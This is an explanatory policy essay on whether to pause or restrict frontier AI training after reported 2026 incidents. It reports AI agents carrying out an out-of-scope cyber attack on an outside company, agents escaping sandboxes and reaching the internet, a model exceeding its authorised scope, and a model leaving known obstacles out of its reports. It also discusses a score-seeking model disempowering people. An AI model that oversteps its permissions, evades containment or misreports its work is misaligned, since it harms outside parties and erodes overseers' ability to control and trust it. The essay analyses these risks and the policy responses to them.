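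Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling AI "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she attributes the July attack to a faulty reward function in a system that was carrying out its assigned task. She sees the incident as a warning about how companies build and contain such systems, and as little evidence of machines escaping human control. Many of the agents wrote in their notes that the attack was out of scope, which complicates her account, but a badly designed reward could have taught them to continue anyway.

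The competing forecasts differ mainly about what comes next.

| Forecast | What people would see before a disaster | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Few warnings** | Little that anyone recognises as a near miss | Repeated near misses that resemble the later, larger failures |
| **Gradual warnings** | Failures that grow in steps and come to light while small | A severe failure with no milder one of its kind before it |
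| **Fading warnings** | Many incidents, then fewer as misbehaviour becomes harder to notice | Fewer incidents, and independent searches that also find less |

Several recognised incidents within one summer count somewhat against the first forecast. They hardly separate the other two, gradual warnings and fading warnings, because both predict small incidents from models like those of 2026. Suppose someone thinks these two equally likely, and that the record so far had a 90 percent chance of occurring if warnings are gradual and an 80 percent chance if they fade. The record should then raise her confidence in gradual warnings from 50 percent to 53 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). The record also contains only the failures that somebody noticed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists as an open research question which deviations are warnings of something worse, and how far people can extrapolate from them.

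It is also hard to judge how serious a given warning is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, at which nobody can restore control and the harm is widespread. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. The July attack began in a test and harmed an outside company, so it has features of both levels. A test is no longer controlled once it reaches an outsider's computers, so anyone who uses the scale to trigger a response should go by where the harm occurs.

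Since nobody can guarantee a clear warning, a government should not wait for one before taking precautions. It can still decide in advance how to respond if one comes. A commenter on the LessWrong post had expected lawmakers to have already required an immediate stop, or at least compulsory publication, after a near miss like July's.

### Perrow's rule and three uses of AI

Perrow sorted technologies by the worst accident they could plausibly cause and by the cost of getting the same benefits another way. His rule leads to different conclusions for different uses of AI.

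| | Worst plausible accident | What people lose without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A model that answers customers' questions** | Bad advice to many people, or leaked records | Quick, cheap answers that staff could also give | Tolerate and improve |
| **An agent with wide permissions** | Anything from lost files to a failed power grid, depending on its access | Some speed, if narrower permissions would do | Restrict |
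| **A training run for a far more capable model** | Disputed, from another break-in to human extinction | Disputed, from some convenience to major medical advances | Depends on the estimates |

The customer-service model is the easy case to judge. It could be replaced cheaply, but Perrow saw no need to abandon a technology whose accidents would be modest.

Apollo Research suggests examining the setting in which an agent works, what its tools enable it to do, and what it has permission to do. A hospital might have an agent that plans staff rotas but can also change pharmacy orders because both programs share a login. The agent doesn't need pharmacy access for its job, so the hospital can remove it without losing anything it wanted. The worst accident would then be an understaffed ward instead of wrong doses. Where a dangerous permission is essential to the job, Apollo Research says that organisations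 should be prepared to forgo some deployments. That advice applies more strongly to an agent that looks for ways around its permissions, since its real access may be wider than anyone intended.

Rules about deployment do not cover training runs. Most of the agents in July ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the harm came before any decision about customers. Apollo Research warns of a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. To avoid disaster, safeguards would have to hold for as long as that state lasted, and each change to the system would bring another chance of disaster. Apollo Research recommends avoiding or delaying that state where possible.

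Operators can safely stop a training run or a test, so complexity and tight coupling are weaker reasons for abandoning training than they were for abandoning nuclear power. The decision depends on the two estimates in Perrow's rule.

| | Forgoing the run costs little | Forgoing the run costs a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| **The worst accident resembles July's** | Tolerate and improve | Tolerate and improve |
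| **The worst accident could kill much of humanity** | Abandon | Restrict, and stop if the risk cannot be made low |

People who disagree about a halt often disagree about which row applies. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can remain in control of AI without drastic intervention, which puts it near the top row on runaway AI. The LessWrong post belongs in the bottom row because it argues that a capable enough score-seeking model would eventually find that disempowering people was the surest way to secure its score, so developers must improve alignment "or development be halted". Mowshowitz also doubts that safeguards alone are enough. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he writes that developers must fix the training that produces such behaviour, and that nobody knows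 how to do so.

The size of the disagreement about risk matters more than its direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's delay would halve the risk of extinction from a training run but postpone medical advances that would have saved 100,000 lives. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, halving it saves an expected 400,000 of the 8 billion people alive, and the delay is worth it. If the risk is 1 in 100 million, halving it saves an expected 40, and the delay is not worth it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write as if even a 5 percent chance of the worst case were conceivable, and a risk that high would make the decision easy. We can't yet determine from tests or accident records which of these numbers is closest to the truth.

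Two further points favour caution. Without a new training run, people would still have the existing models, so they would lose only what the new one would add. Everyone is also at risk, and most people have no say. But Perrow reserved abandonment for systems that he thought no human effort could make safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that progress in intelligence "does not guarantee progress in alignment", which is a much weaker claim than that alignment is impossible. Under this much uncertainty, the rule seems to support restriction, meaning that a run should wait until its developer has shown outsiders that specific controls work.

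### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused work several times in 2026, each time for a limited period. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tried smaller ones. It also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research computers, then let this work resume case by case. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays.

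Weak barriers were only part of the reason. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. The episode is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful, because it turned up flaws nobody had known about. But OpenAI alone judged that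 it was safe to restart, and the public learned the details three weeks later.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept that model from the public but did not much change the course of the series.

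Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known call for a slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Less than seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The two positions are consistent if one company's pause merely lets others overtake it. They also show that a company's promise is unreliable once keeping it would hurt the company, and no company can achieve the industry-wide coordination Amodei wants alone.

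On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. None of these requires a company to stop anything, and the accord creates no legal requirements. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), adds that a new federal task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the beginning of February 2027.

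The accord's signatories agreed to deadlines when they met US officials on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day. It is too early to judge compliance. An auditor who could verify fixes would fill a gap, since METR and Redwood Research had been unable to report that OpenAI's repairs worked. The auditor's value will depend heavily on whether it can publish unfavorable findings.

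Other proposals would limit progress itself. In November, Westover and Nathan Sheffield of Redwood Research wrote that they would like to restrict, by law or by agreement, the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. This would be gentler than a ban, because companies could still serve customers and study safety. But it would be hard to decide which work to restrict, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful and more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would control the industry's pace through standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which would slow a careless company more than a careful one.

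### Objections to a halt

Some people want more than pacing. David Krueger, who runs the advocacy group Evitable, wants to end the race to build AI that replaces people. When others praised OpenAI for disclosing the July attack, he said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk", according to Common Dreams.

The usual objection to a halt is that rivals would keep developing AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while adversaries improve their attacks. American policy leans the same way. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* summarises the White House's 2025 plan as a strategy for winning the "AI race". The objection is strong against a long halt by one country but weaker against a joint halt. It also assumes that the leading country can control what it has built, because its lead would not protect it from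 its own accident.

Defensive work could also continue during a halt to training. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into its more secure environments in August. Defenders could keep using existing models to find and patch flaws. They would find them more slowly than with a stronger model, but Bensinger reports OpenAI's warning that Astra also makes weaknesses "easier to exploit".

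A halt would also delay benefits. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said that the model had cut the time needed to research cat-sitters from 30 minutes to about five and a half, and the time for a job search from five hours to under three minutes. A halt to new training would leave these gains in place, since the model already exists. The serious loss would be whatever later models might do for medicine or science, and the deaths of people waiting for a treatment would matter as much as deaths in an accident. Supporters of a halt can reply that we would lose only the benefits of the years a delay lasts, whereas extinction would mean losing all of them. That reply works only if there is a way to end the halt, because without agreed conditions for restarting, the delay could last indefinitely and the benefits might never arrive.

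Finally, a halt could concentrate power. The companies with the best models when it began would keep their advantage, and some authority would have to decide who could train what. Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of a government that chooses which models people may publish also applies here. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, came away from the attack on his company wanting nearly the opposite of a halt, with AI safety worked out in the open and broad access to AI for every defender.

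The race also concentrates power, because few companies can afford to stay in it. A limit on only the largest training runs would bind those companies first. But enforcing it would require inspecting their data centres, and officials who can stop one kind of computing may be tempted to stop others. Legislators could reduce that danger by writing the size threshold into the statute, letting companies appeal to the courts, and making the limit expire unless the legislature votes to renew it.
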